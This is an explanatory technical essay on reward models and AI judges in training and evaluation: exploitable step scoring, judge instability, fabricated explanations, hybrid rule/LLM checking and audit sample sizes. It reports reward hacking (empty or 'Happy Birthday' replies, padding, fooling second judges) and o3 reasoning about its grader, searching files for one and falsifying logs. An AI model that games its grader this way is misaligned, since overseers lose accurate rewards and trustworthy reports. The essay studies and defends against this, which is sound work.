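A policy can exploit step scores in more ways than answer scores, because it can change the number, order and type of its steps. Even if each score is reasonable, the way the training algorithm adds up the scores can create a problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on mathematics.

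Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues credited it with the lowest of those rewards instead, and gave no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. Suppose a solution has two planning steps, which the judge scores highly, followed by two flawed calculations.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
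|---|---|---|---|
| "First, I will find the total" | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| "Then I will subtract the broken pens" | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| First calculation | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second calculation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Training with the sum encourages the opening plan and discourages the calculations, so Cheng and colleagues' model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training with the minimum raised the average to 49.3, slightly better than the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone.

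Using the minimum only delayed the hacking. At step 270, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and the same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. The policy had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give an empty reply. The judge scores each step from what comes before it, so its scores didn't account for the missing solution, and it detected no error in the replies.

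Adding a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best result, 53.3. But a similar run collapsed too when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Long, repetitive solutions with correct answers first appeared at step 361. The answer check accepted them, the process reward model did not penalise the repetition, and the run collapsed by step 365.

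Padding is another risk. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) measured how published judges respond to it by inserting steps that restated earlier ones, leaving the answer and its correctness unchanged. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by more than 10% for 47.6% of the chains. The share was 22.4% for Math-Shepherd, although its average score fell slightly, and 1.9% for a third judge. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to reordering the steps, which raised its scores by more than 10% for 32.8% of the chains.

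These figures come from editing chains of thought, without training a policy. They show which tricks would raise a judge's score, but a policy might never learn them. Some evidence suggests that policies do learn wording that raises step judges' scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model. Outside mathematics, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that altering an agent's reasoning alone can mislead language-model judges.

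### Models that reason about their grader

In all these experiments, a policy can find a flaw by chance and keep exploiting it because doing so earns reward. Some models also reason explicitly about how they might be graded, which could help them find flaws much faster. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented.

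Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned a possible test of the model's alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On an impossible coding task, o3 considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another test, it speculated that the training environment might score responses by looking for certain keywords. It also searched the files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming rose even in a test where the length hardly changed. OpenAI has seen the same trend in newer models.

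A model can think about its grader without cheating it, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments over this period. But a model that guesses its grader's rules may need less luck to find a flaw in the grader. If the grader is a language model that is swayed by confident wording, that flaw is easy to guess.

Developers can search the reasoning for such remarks, and an increase is a good reason to inspect the judge. Finding none is weak evidence of safety. Some remarks were hard to recognise because o3 came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses between late capabilities training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing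 such thoughts down. Google's accidental penalty on reasoning suggests that penalising the remarks would make this harder to find out.

### A test run with a second judge

Moya and colleagues prove that an ordinary training record, including the reward curve, can't show whether a policy is exploiting the judge. If the judge gives the same verdicts in two cases, the rewards, updates and logs are also the same, even if every response it accepts is correct in one case and half are wrong in the other. Telling the cases apart requires information about correctness from outside the judge.

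A developer can get this information from a trial run:

1. Before training, try the judge on padded, empty and irrelevant responses as well as good ones, and repair any obvious flaws.
2. Choose a second judge that differs from the first, and have people label a sample to check it. Keep its scores and the human labels out of the reward.
3. Train the policy, saving a copy at regular intervals.
4. Have both judges score the same fresh attempts from each copy, and have people label some of them without seeing either score.
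5. Plot the reward and the independent scores on one chart.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their second judge and scored responses to 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. When the judge scores steps, checking the final answers can provide another curve with almost no extra effort. Cheng and colleagues spotted the "Happy Birthday" problem this way. Checking answers would miss a policy that pads its reasoning or reaches right answers through bad steps, so people still need to label some of the reasoning.

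The results might look like these invented ones:

| Training step | Accepted by the judge in the reward | Accepted by people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 52% | 3 |
| 100 | 64% | 60% | 4 |
| 200 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 300 | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| 400 | 93% | 48% | 45 |

The developer should stop at step 300. The human verdicts have hardly changed since step 200, but the reward has risen by 9 points, so the policy is getting more reward without improving. A steady gap between the reward and the human verdicts is less worrying. The checker for the out-of-date gate was wrong by a wide margin, but the policy still learned well from it because the checker's ranking was nearly right.

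Small samples make the gap noisy. If people accept 80% of solutions, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way with a sample of 200, and about 2.5 with 1,000. With 200 labels, a three-point increase in the gap between two checkpoints may be noise, but growth over several checkpoints in a row is a good reason to pause.

Other signs take no extra effort to monitor. A sudden jump in the reward is suspicious, as are a rapid change in the number or length of steps, more repetition, and the same opening in most responses. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". The developer should also log how often all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, because if this happens often, the policy may have stopped learning from training.

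The table shows when hacking became visible in different studies. The steps vary in size, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how short a trial can be.

| Judge in the reward | Hacking visible from |
|---|---|
| Step scores, added up | step 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | step 270 |
| Rule that checks only the trains' labels | about step 250 |
| Fine-tuned judge of answers | about step 450 |
| Rubric judges with planted biases | steps 68 to 478, or never |

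A trial of 200 steps would have missed most of these problems. Such a trial can show that a judge is bad but not that it is good, so the independent checks have to continue through the full run. They also need to be frequent near the end, because the run with doubled step scores collapsed about four steps after its first warning.

The policy may also learn to fool the second judge, even though that judge has no influence on the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against a reasoning judge and produced outputs that also misled the stronger judge researchers were using as the standard. Flattering or confident wording can raise the scores that many language models give. If the two judges come from the same family or read the same rubric, their agreement is weak evidence, and the human labels matter more.

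When the curves separate, the developer can return to the last copy of the policy from before that point and read the attempts that scored high with the training judge but low with the second judge or with people. These attempts usually show which flaw in the judge the policy has found. Once repaired, the judge needs to be tested again, preferably with a stronger policy, which may easily find flaws that the first one missed.

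Moya and colleagues went further and used outside labels to correct the training itself. At each update, they pushed the policy away from accepted responses that an audit had found wrong, without slowing the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. A program that knew the right digits could supply those labels, but human labels would be expensive. Cheng and colleagues generated 512 solutions per training step, so if the judge accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would take 64 human verdicts per step, or 32,000 over 500 steps. Labels used in the reward are also no longer independent, so the developer would need a separate set to check whether the correction had worked.

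## Combining rules, language models and human review

People can re-judge only a small share of the cases an automatic judge handles. Their control over the rest depends on the kind of judge they chose.

| | Rule-based judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The people who write the code and the answer key | The people who write the rubric or label the examples, but the model interprets them |
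| Can people reproduce a verdict? | Yes, with the same code and data | Often, but not reliably for close cases |
| Can people trust the reason? | Yes, because the reason is the calculation behind the verdict | Not without testing, because the explanation may not be what led to the verdict |
| What goes unseen | Everything that no rule covers, which people can work out from the code | Errors the model overlooks, which people can find only by testing it |
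| What an update changes | The verdicts affected by the edited lines | Possibly any verdict |

### What people keep and lose

Both kinds of judge start from human decisions. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule-based judge usually compares an output with an answer or test attached to that task, while a learned judge applies criteria from earlier human judgments to new cases. A reviewer who disputes a rule-based verdict can therefore look up the answer and the line of code. If the dispute is over a language model's reading of a rubric, the reviewer can rewrite the rubric, but the model will have to interpret the new wording too. Some rewards use neither standard and rely on the model's own certainty or on agreement among its answers. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less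 on independent evidence.

A language model covers more than rules do, but as Mohammadi's comparison showed, people can't predict what the model will miss by reading its instructions, the way they can by reading the rules' code.

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on identical input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero, and gave the same verdict all ten times for only 40 pairs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual verdicts changed on an identical rerun, although this test compared two closely matched models, which makes verdicts less stable. The totals were much steadier, with Gemini picking the same overall winner every time and the overall score in the other test moving by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. This instability therefore matters little for a benchmark's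 overall result, but a person who appeals a single verdict might get a different one just by asking again.

Changing the judge's version can have a much larger effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared an earlier and a later version of both Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of submitted papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points with the later Opus and 53 with the later Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. Whether or not the later versions are better judges, a pass mark chosen for an earlier version needs checking against new human decisions.

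Some vendors can point an existing model name at a different model, so developers may not know that the version of their judge has changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed and at the end. One judge failed on all 12 because its provider had stopped accepting requests for it partway through the study.

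*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a similar test before a new judge scores anything important. The developer has the new judge score a fixed set of cases from the same field, then compares its scores with the old judge's.

| New judge's scores | What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Every score is one point lower | Add one point to the new scores |
| 5, 3, 9, 7 | The order | Rescore the old cases with the new judge |
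| 7, 7, 7, 7 | The judge no longer tells the solutions apart | Don't use its scores |

With rules, the developer can read the edited lines and rerun the code on old cases to list every verdict that changes. Updates to a library or chess engine that the code uses can also change verdicts, so the log should include the library and engine versions.

### Explanations made up to fit the verdict

When a rule-based judge rejects "12 × 15 = 170", it can report the comparison with 180 that led to the rejection. A language-model judge can write an explanation too, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

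Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by changing information that should make no difference. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program. They then swapped the labels, or replaced them with a credible-looking but meaningless badge. The texts stayed the same, so the labels were probably the cause of any changes in the verdicts or explanations.

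After seeing the swapped labels and then the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Some also adapted their explanations to the label when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means every explanation used language matching the label, Mistral scored about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three scored 0.10 or less. The meaningless badge affected Mistral and Llama about as much as the real labels did.

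Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed overall when the verdict stayed the same, and reported 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are hard to believe because, by their formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and two explanations of the same comparison should score much lower.

Their remedy requires the judge to record its evidence before it ranks the summaries. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, each with a supporting quotation, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking. With this procedure, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the true labels. They also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons between equivalent summaries, which they almost never did when they gave a verdict directly.

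Just telling the judges to reason through the same four criteria worked much less well. They still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, and padding one summary with redundant text swayed them more than it swayed judges that gave a direct verdict. A list of criteria can evidently give a judge more ways to justify a preference unrelated to the evidence.

The judges were small models, the task was summarisation, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Leading models may be much harder to sway, but developers can easily run the test on their own judge. They could label a chain of thought "written by an expert", then label the same one "written by a student", and see whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

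Code can catch some bad explanations. *VERDI* (2026) searches the judge's finished text for made-up quotations and calculates how well its steps match its verdict:

step–verdict alignment = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

If four out of five steps find a claim unsupported and the judge still accepts it, the alignment is 0.2, and a person should look at the case. The measure can expose a careless explanation in this way, but it can't expose a consistent one made up afterwards, because a judge that settles on a verdict first and then writes five steps to match will score 1.

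### Reviewers who work with AI critiques

An explanation that doesn't reflect the judge's real reasons does more harm if it also persuades the reviewer. Explanations can help people overall even if people still accept many of the AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, a US law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw explanations written by a language model.

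Out of 100 such questions, the AI gets 60 right and 40 wrong. People who saw the explanations agreed with 89.2% of the right answers (about 53.5) and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones (19). They therefore made about 27.5 mistakes, 21 of them on questions the AI got wrong. A tired reviewer would probably catch fewer of the AI's errors. These explanations also got the highest ratings for clarity and trust, so a reviewer who finds a critique convincing may still be misled by it.

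Reviewers who read the same critique may also come to judge more alike. In a very small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper on the basis of one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish that the critique caused the narrower range. But if it did, auditors who show reviewers the judge's critique could mistake its influence for strong agreement among people.

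AI assistance may have a small average effect on review scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which found signs of AI assistance in at least 15.8% of them. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same papers. This difference may still decide borderline cases, since the analysis linked AI assistance to a 3.1% increase in the probability of acceptance.

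People are prone to some of the same biases as language-model judges. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. Their judgments also drifted over three rounds.

Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the judge's. They can then read the judge's explanation and revise their verdict if it reveals something they missed. If the log keeps the original and revised verdicts, and a third person settles some of the changed cases, the developer can see how often the explanations help or mislead reviewers. Including a few old cases in every batch helps to detect drift.

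When another language model is the reviewer, detailed records of how the work was done can mislead it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by models checking work for compliance with rules. The records led susceptible models to confidently reject correct work, but didn't cause them to miss errors.

### Rules and models on easy and hard answers

How much work reaches human reviewers depends on what the automatic judges can settle. For final answers, what they can settle varies greatly with the answer's form.

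Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two collections of problems, DeepScaleR and their own Principia collection. Many of the DeepScaleR answers are numbers or simple expressions. The Principia answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, which people can write in many equivalent ways. Three judges compared the model's answers with the reference answers: math-verify, which is rule-based; general-verifier, a small language model fine-tuned for the task; and GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose language model. The average test score was 13.31 before training, and the table shows the average after training.

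| Judge in the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of judge made a very large difference for complex answers but hardly any for simpler ones. The rules failed to match equivalent answers that differed only in notation, such as −4ni and −4in.

GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage on Principia because it had written the problems and produced the answer key by majority vote over eight attempts. Another language model, o3, graded the complex answers in the tests. But the ranking was the same on AIME, a US mathematics competition whose whole-number answers are easy to grade. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model being trained scored 12.5% before training. After training on Principia, it scored 5.5% with math-verify, 0.4% with general-verifier and 22.7%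 with GPT-OSS-120B.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the judges on 200 adversarial cases, chosen because math-verify and o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, with 100 disagreements in each direction. Two people labelled each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed. In these cases, o3 was right 94.05% of the time and math-verify the remaining 5.95%. This shows which judge to trust when the two disagree, but not how accurate math-verify is overall, because the test excludes every case on which the judges agreed.

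The published precision and recall show that math-verify rejected 75 answers, 70 of which were equivalent to the reference, and accepted 93, 88 of which were not. Huang and colleagues found that nearly every answer accepted by rules was right, but the 88 wrong acceptances suggest that developers shouldn't assume the same for matrices or piecewise functions. The test can't show how common such acceptances are, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose how many to include.

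On the same cases, general-verifier agreed with people 82.7% of the time, but training with it on Principia gave the worst result. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect judge can seriously harm training. It is also another example where results on a fixed test did not predict which judge was better for training.

### Dividing the work

The simplest combination runs the rules first and has a language model recheck whatever they reject, which modestly improved results in Huang and colleagues' training runs. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement to label solutions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Programs extracted the answers and compared them with the answer key, and Llama 3 70B judged any mismatches and unclear cases. They also write that a solution had to pass both checks to count as correct, which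 would make the recheck pointless, so the exact rule is unclear. The programs settled most cases, so most verdicts took little compute and are reproducible. However, nothing rechecks the answers that the rules accept. For answers as complex as those in Principia, the language model should also recheck a random sample of the accepted answers.

For reasoning steps, the work should be divided differently, by type of claim. A calculator can check the equations in the pens solution, while a language model checks whether the solution uses the numbers as the question defines them. The calculator's result should be final on arithmetic, because those verdicts are no longer reproducible if the language model can overrule them.

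A language model can also read the reasoning and leave the judgment to code. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) used this approach in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* to study how GPT-5.2 solves allocation and matching problems. In one type of problem, the members of two groups rank each other, possibly with ties, and the model has to pair them off. The solution fails if two people who aren't paired together each like the other at least as much as their own partner. A program can test this by checking every possible pair. Hosseini and colleagues compared their checking programs with an exhaustive search on 1,800 small random problems and found no disagreements.

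They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro copy out specific passages from the explanations in 720 of GPT-5.2's responses, such as the name of the algorithm, the rule for breaking ties and any check of the result, and return an empty field if it found none. Code checked whether each solution was correct. On the larger matching problems, GPT-5.2 still named a suitable algorithm but usually asserted the outcome without carrying out the steps. Only 1 of its 60 answers to solvable problems of this type and size was a valid matching. A judge that gave credit for naming the right method would have overrated the explanations.

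This arrangement makes a reviewer's job easier, because a program can confirm that each quotation appears in the original. However, Hosseini and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to judge whether each explanation followed a standard strategy fully, partly or not at all. When two more models repeated the analysis on a subset, all three agreed on about 95% of the explanations for two problem types but only 43% for another. On that type, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave valid arguments that weren't the textbook ones. GPT-5.2 also wrote its explanations after its answers, so even an accurately quoted explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

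In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), an agent uses ordinary language to answer questions about a program. The method then translates the agent's reasoning steps into a formal representation that verification tools can check. The agent can work directly on unfamiliar code and ignore irrelevant details, while the tools determine whether the formal steps hold. People still have to audit the translations, because a tool may correctly approve a formal step that differs from the one the agent wrote.

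Human reviewers can then concentrate on the cases where the automatic judges disagree. Suppose a set of rules and a language model judge 10,000 solutions and disagree on 500. People settle those 500, but some of the other 9,500 may contain errors that both judges missed, so people also need to read a random sample of them.

### How many cases to audit

If people find errors in a share p of n randomly chosen verdicts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

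margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 30 errors in 300 cases, the estimated error rate p is 10%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.09 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin to 1.7 points requires four times as many cases, or 1,200.

This formula doesn't work for a sample with no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, the developer can calculate how likely such a sample would be if the true error rate were 1%. Each case would have a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance of 299 correct cases in a row would be 0.99^299, or 4.95%. This is just below 5%, so finding no errors in 299 cases supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate under 1%.

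| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none contains an error |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If the sample contains one error, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 473 cases. The developer should set the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

Jiang and colleagues checked 100 of Llama's verdicts by hand and agreed with over 95% of them. If they disagreed with four, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. Most of the labels came from the programs alone, and the audit didn't cover those.

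Samples of these sizes take longer to check when the material is harder. Checking 299 proofs of ten steps each would take about 800 hours at the 16 minutes per step that Hard2Verify required. Checking 59 would take about 160 hours but could rule out only error rates of 5% or more.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Claims from the same document often aren't, because one bad source can spoil several of them. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases from each document and ρ is the correlation between them. If reviewers check 30 claims from each of ten reports and ρ is 0.1, the sample of 300 is equivalent to only about 77 independent claims (300 / 3.9). The margin of error for a 10% error rate then grows from 3.4 to 6.7 percentage points.

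Human reviewers can't find the errors a judge misses if they audit only the cases it flags, even if that seems efficient.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and wrong | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged, but right | 100 | 100 |
| Passed, but wrong | 100 | 1,900 |
| Passed, and right | 9,400 | 7,600 |
| Share of wrong solutions caught | 80% | 17% |

A reviewer who reads all 500 flagged solutions finds 400 errors and 100 false alarms with either judge. The judges differ only in the solutions they pass. A random sample of 300 passed solutions would contain about 3 wrong ones with Judge A and 60 with Judge B.

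Suppose the reviewer finds 6 errors. The estimate is then 2% of 9,500, or 190 missed errors, so the judge caught 400 out of 590, or 68%. This estimate is uncertain because the sample contains so few errors. The judge could have missed anywhere from about 70 to 410, which means it caught between 85% and 49%. When errors are rare, people have to read many passed cases to measure the misses precisely.

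### A separate judge for the result

The judge used in training should not also grade the result. If it does, it will count the bad answers it rewarded in training as successes.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems against language-model judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. A developer who relied on the judge's acceptance rate would have greatly overstated the models' progress.

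The gap can be even wider when the task has no checkable answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges based on Qwen3-1.7B, and all of them eventually earned very high rewards from those judges. When GPT-OSS-120B graded the same policies, those trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring had dropped to a very low level. Policies trained against reasoning judges also declined, but more slowly and from a higher peak. Huang and colleagues found reasoning judges easier to fool in their tests of answer checking, so it isn't safe to assume that either design resists exploitation better.

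*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes a hidden check for questions with definite answers. Each question has a reference answer from an independent source, and the developer compares the judge's verdicts with these answers throughout training. The reference answers never appear in a prompt or affect the reward.

Model selection can also exploit a judge's errors, even if the judge wasn't used in training. A developer who saves 50 versions of a policy and keeps the one that the evaluation judge scores highest has partly selected for that judge's mistakes. The chosen version needs a fresh test, preferably with human labels.

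Rules need the same separation. The weaker judge in Helff and colleagues' experiment with trains would have graded the policy's trick answers as correct.

### Choosing a judge

The answers to some questions limit the options for others, so it makes sense to ask them in this order:

1. Will the verdict train a model, evaluate it or alert a person?
2. Which text does the judge need to read, and could scoring that text teach the model to hide something?
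3. Which claims can people check against something other than a model's opinion?
4. How much would each of those checks prove?
5. How well does a language-model judge match experts on the remaining claims?
6. If the verdict will be a reward, what does a policy learn from it in a trial run?
7. Who settles disagreements between judges, and how many other cases will people read?
8. Who or what will grade the result independently, and what happens if a judge changes?

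*Grading the Graders* (2026) ranks checks by how much they prove. The lowest is a model's own statement that it has checked its work. Higher levels are rules derived from the problem, tests of whether an answer is correct, tests of whether it is complete, and proof systems for a whole domain. If a model solves x² = 4 and answers only x = 2, substitution shows that 2 is a solution, but a completeness test would show that −2 is missing.

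Suppose a developer is training a model on 50,000 mathematics problems, 40,000 with numerical answers and 10,000 with formulas or matrices as answers. The verdicts will be used as rewards, so the main danger is accepting incorrect work. The developer initially rewards only the final answer, to avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought.

Code can compare the numerical answers. For the formulas and matrices, the developer tests a strong general-purpose language model on a few hundred pairs that people have labelled, including pairs that the code marks as equal. If no judge is good enough, it is probably better to leave out the 10,000 problems, because Aggarwal and colleagues got poor results when they trained on Principia with the two weaker judges.

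The developer should next do a trial run in which people settle disagreements between the code and the language model. They also regularly read a random sample of accepted solutions in full to see how many reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If many do, the developer can ask for a separate written solution and score its steps, using code to check the equations and a language model to check the rest.

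The final evaluation uses new problems with hidden reference answers and a judge that was not used in training. People also check 299 of the answers the judge accepts. If all 299 are correct, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. This claim covers only the answers, so the reasoning needs a separate audit.

**An evaluation of an agent's research report.** Suppose several AI agents have each searched the web and written reports on questions such as whether a city should replace its diesel buses. The developer wants to know which agent is best. The verdicts won't be used for training, so people can correct mistakes before publishing the results. But the questions have no single right answer, and the quality of a report depends on many claims of different kinds.

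Code can check whether each cited page exists, whether the quotations appear on it and whether the sums in a cost table are right. A language model can match each claim with the passage cited for it, then judge whether the passage supports the claim. Following Tapwal and colleagues' procedure, the model should record the relevant quotations before it gives a score, and it shouldn't be told which agent wrote the report.

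Experts are most useful for judging sources and context. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that relied on an inauthentic source when checking a claim about gun laws and wrongly concluded that the claim was true. Professional fact-checkers treated that source only as an example of where the claim was spreading, and distinguished a ban on assault weapons from a complete ban on guns. A program that only checked whether the quoted words appeared on the cited page could have missed both problems.

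Sahnan and colleagues' system lets an expert comment on individual reasoning steps. An editing module then removes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the corrected text. People who tried the system preferred it to correcting the model through conversation. The system is a promising way to improve a report, but an evaluation has to grade the version the agent wrote without help. The developer should also keep the original reasoning, because the edited text no longer records what the agent did.

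Reviewers learn more by checking a few claims in many reports than many claims in a few. If ρ is 0.1, checking five claims in each of 60 reports gives as much information as checking about 214 independent claims, while checking 30 claims in each of ten reports gives only as much as checking 77. Even a large sample of claims can't show what a report left out, so before reading any reports, an expert should list the points that a good one must cover.

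The same version of the judge should grade every agent, and close comparisons need several runs. If the vendor withdraws that version halfway through, the developer can test the replacement on a fixed set of reports. If the scores differ from the old ones by anything other than a constant amount, the developer will have to regrade the earlier agents.
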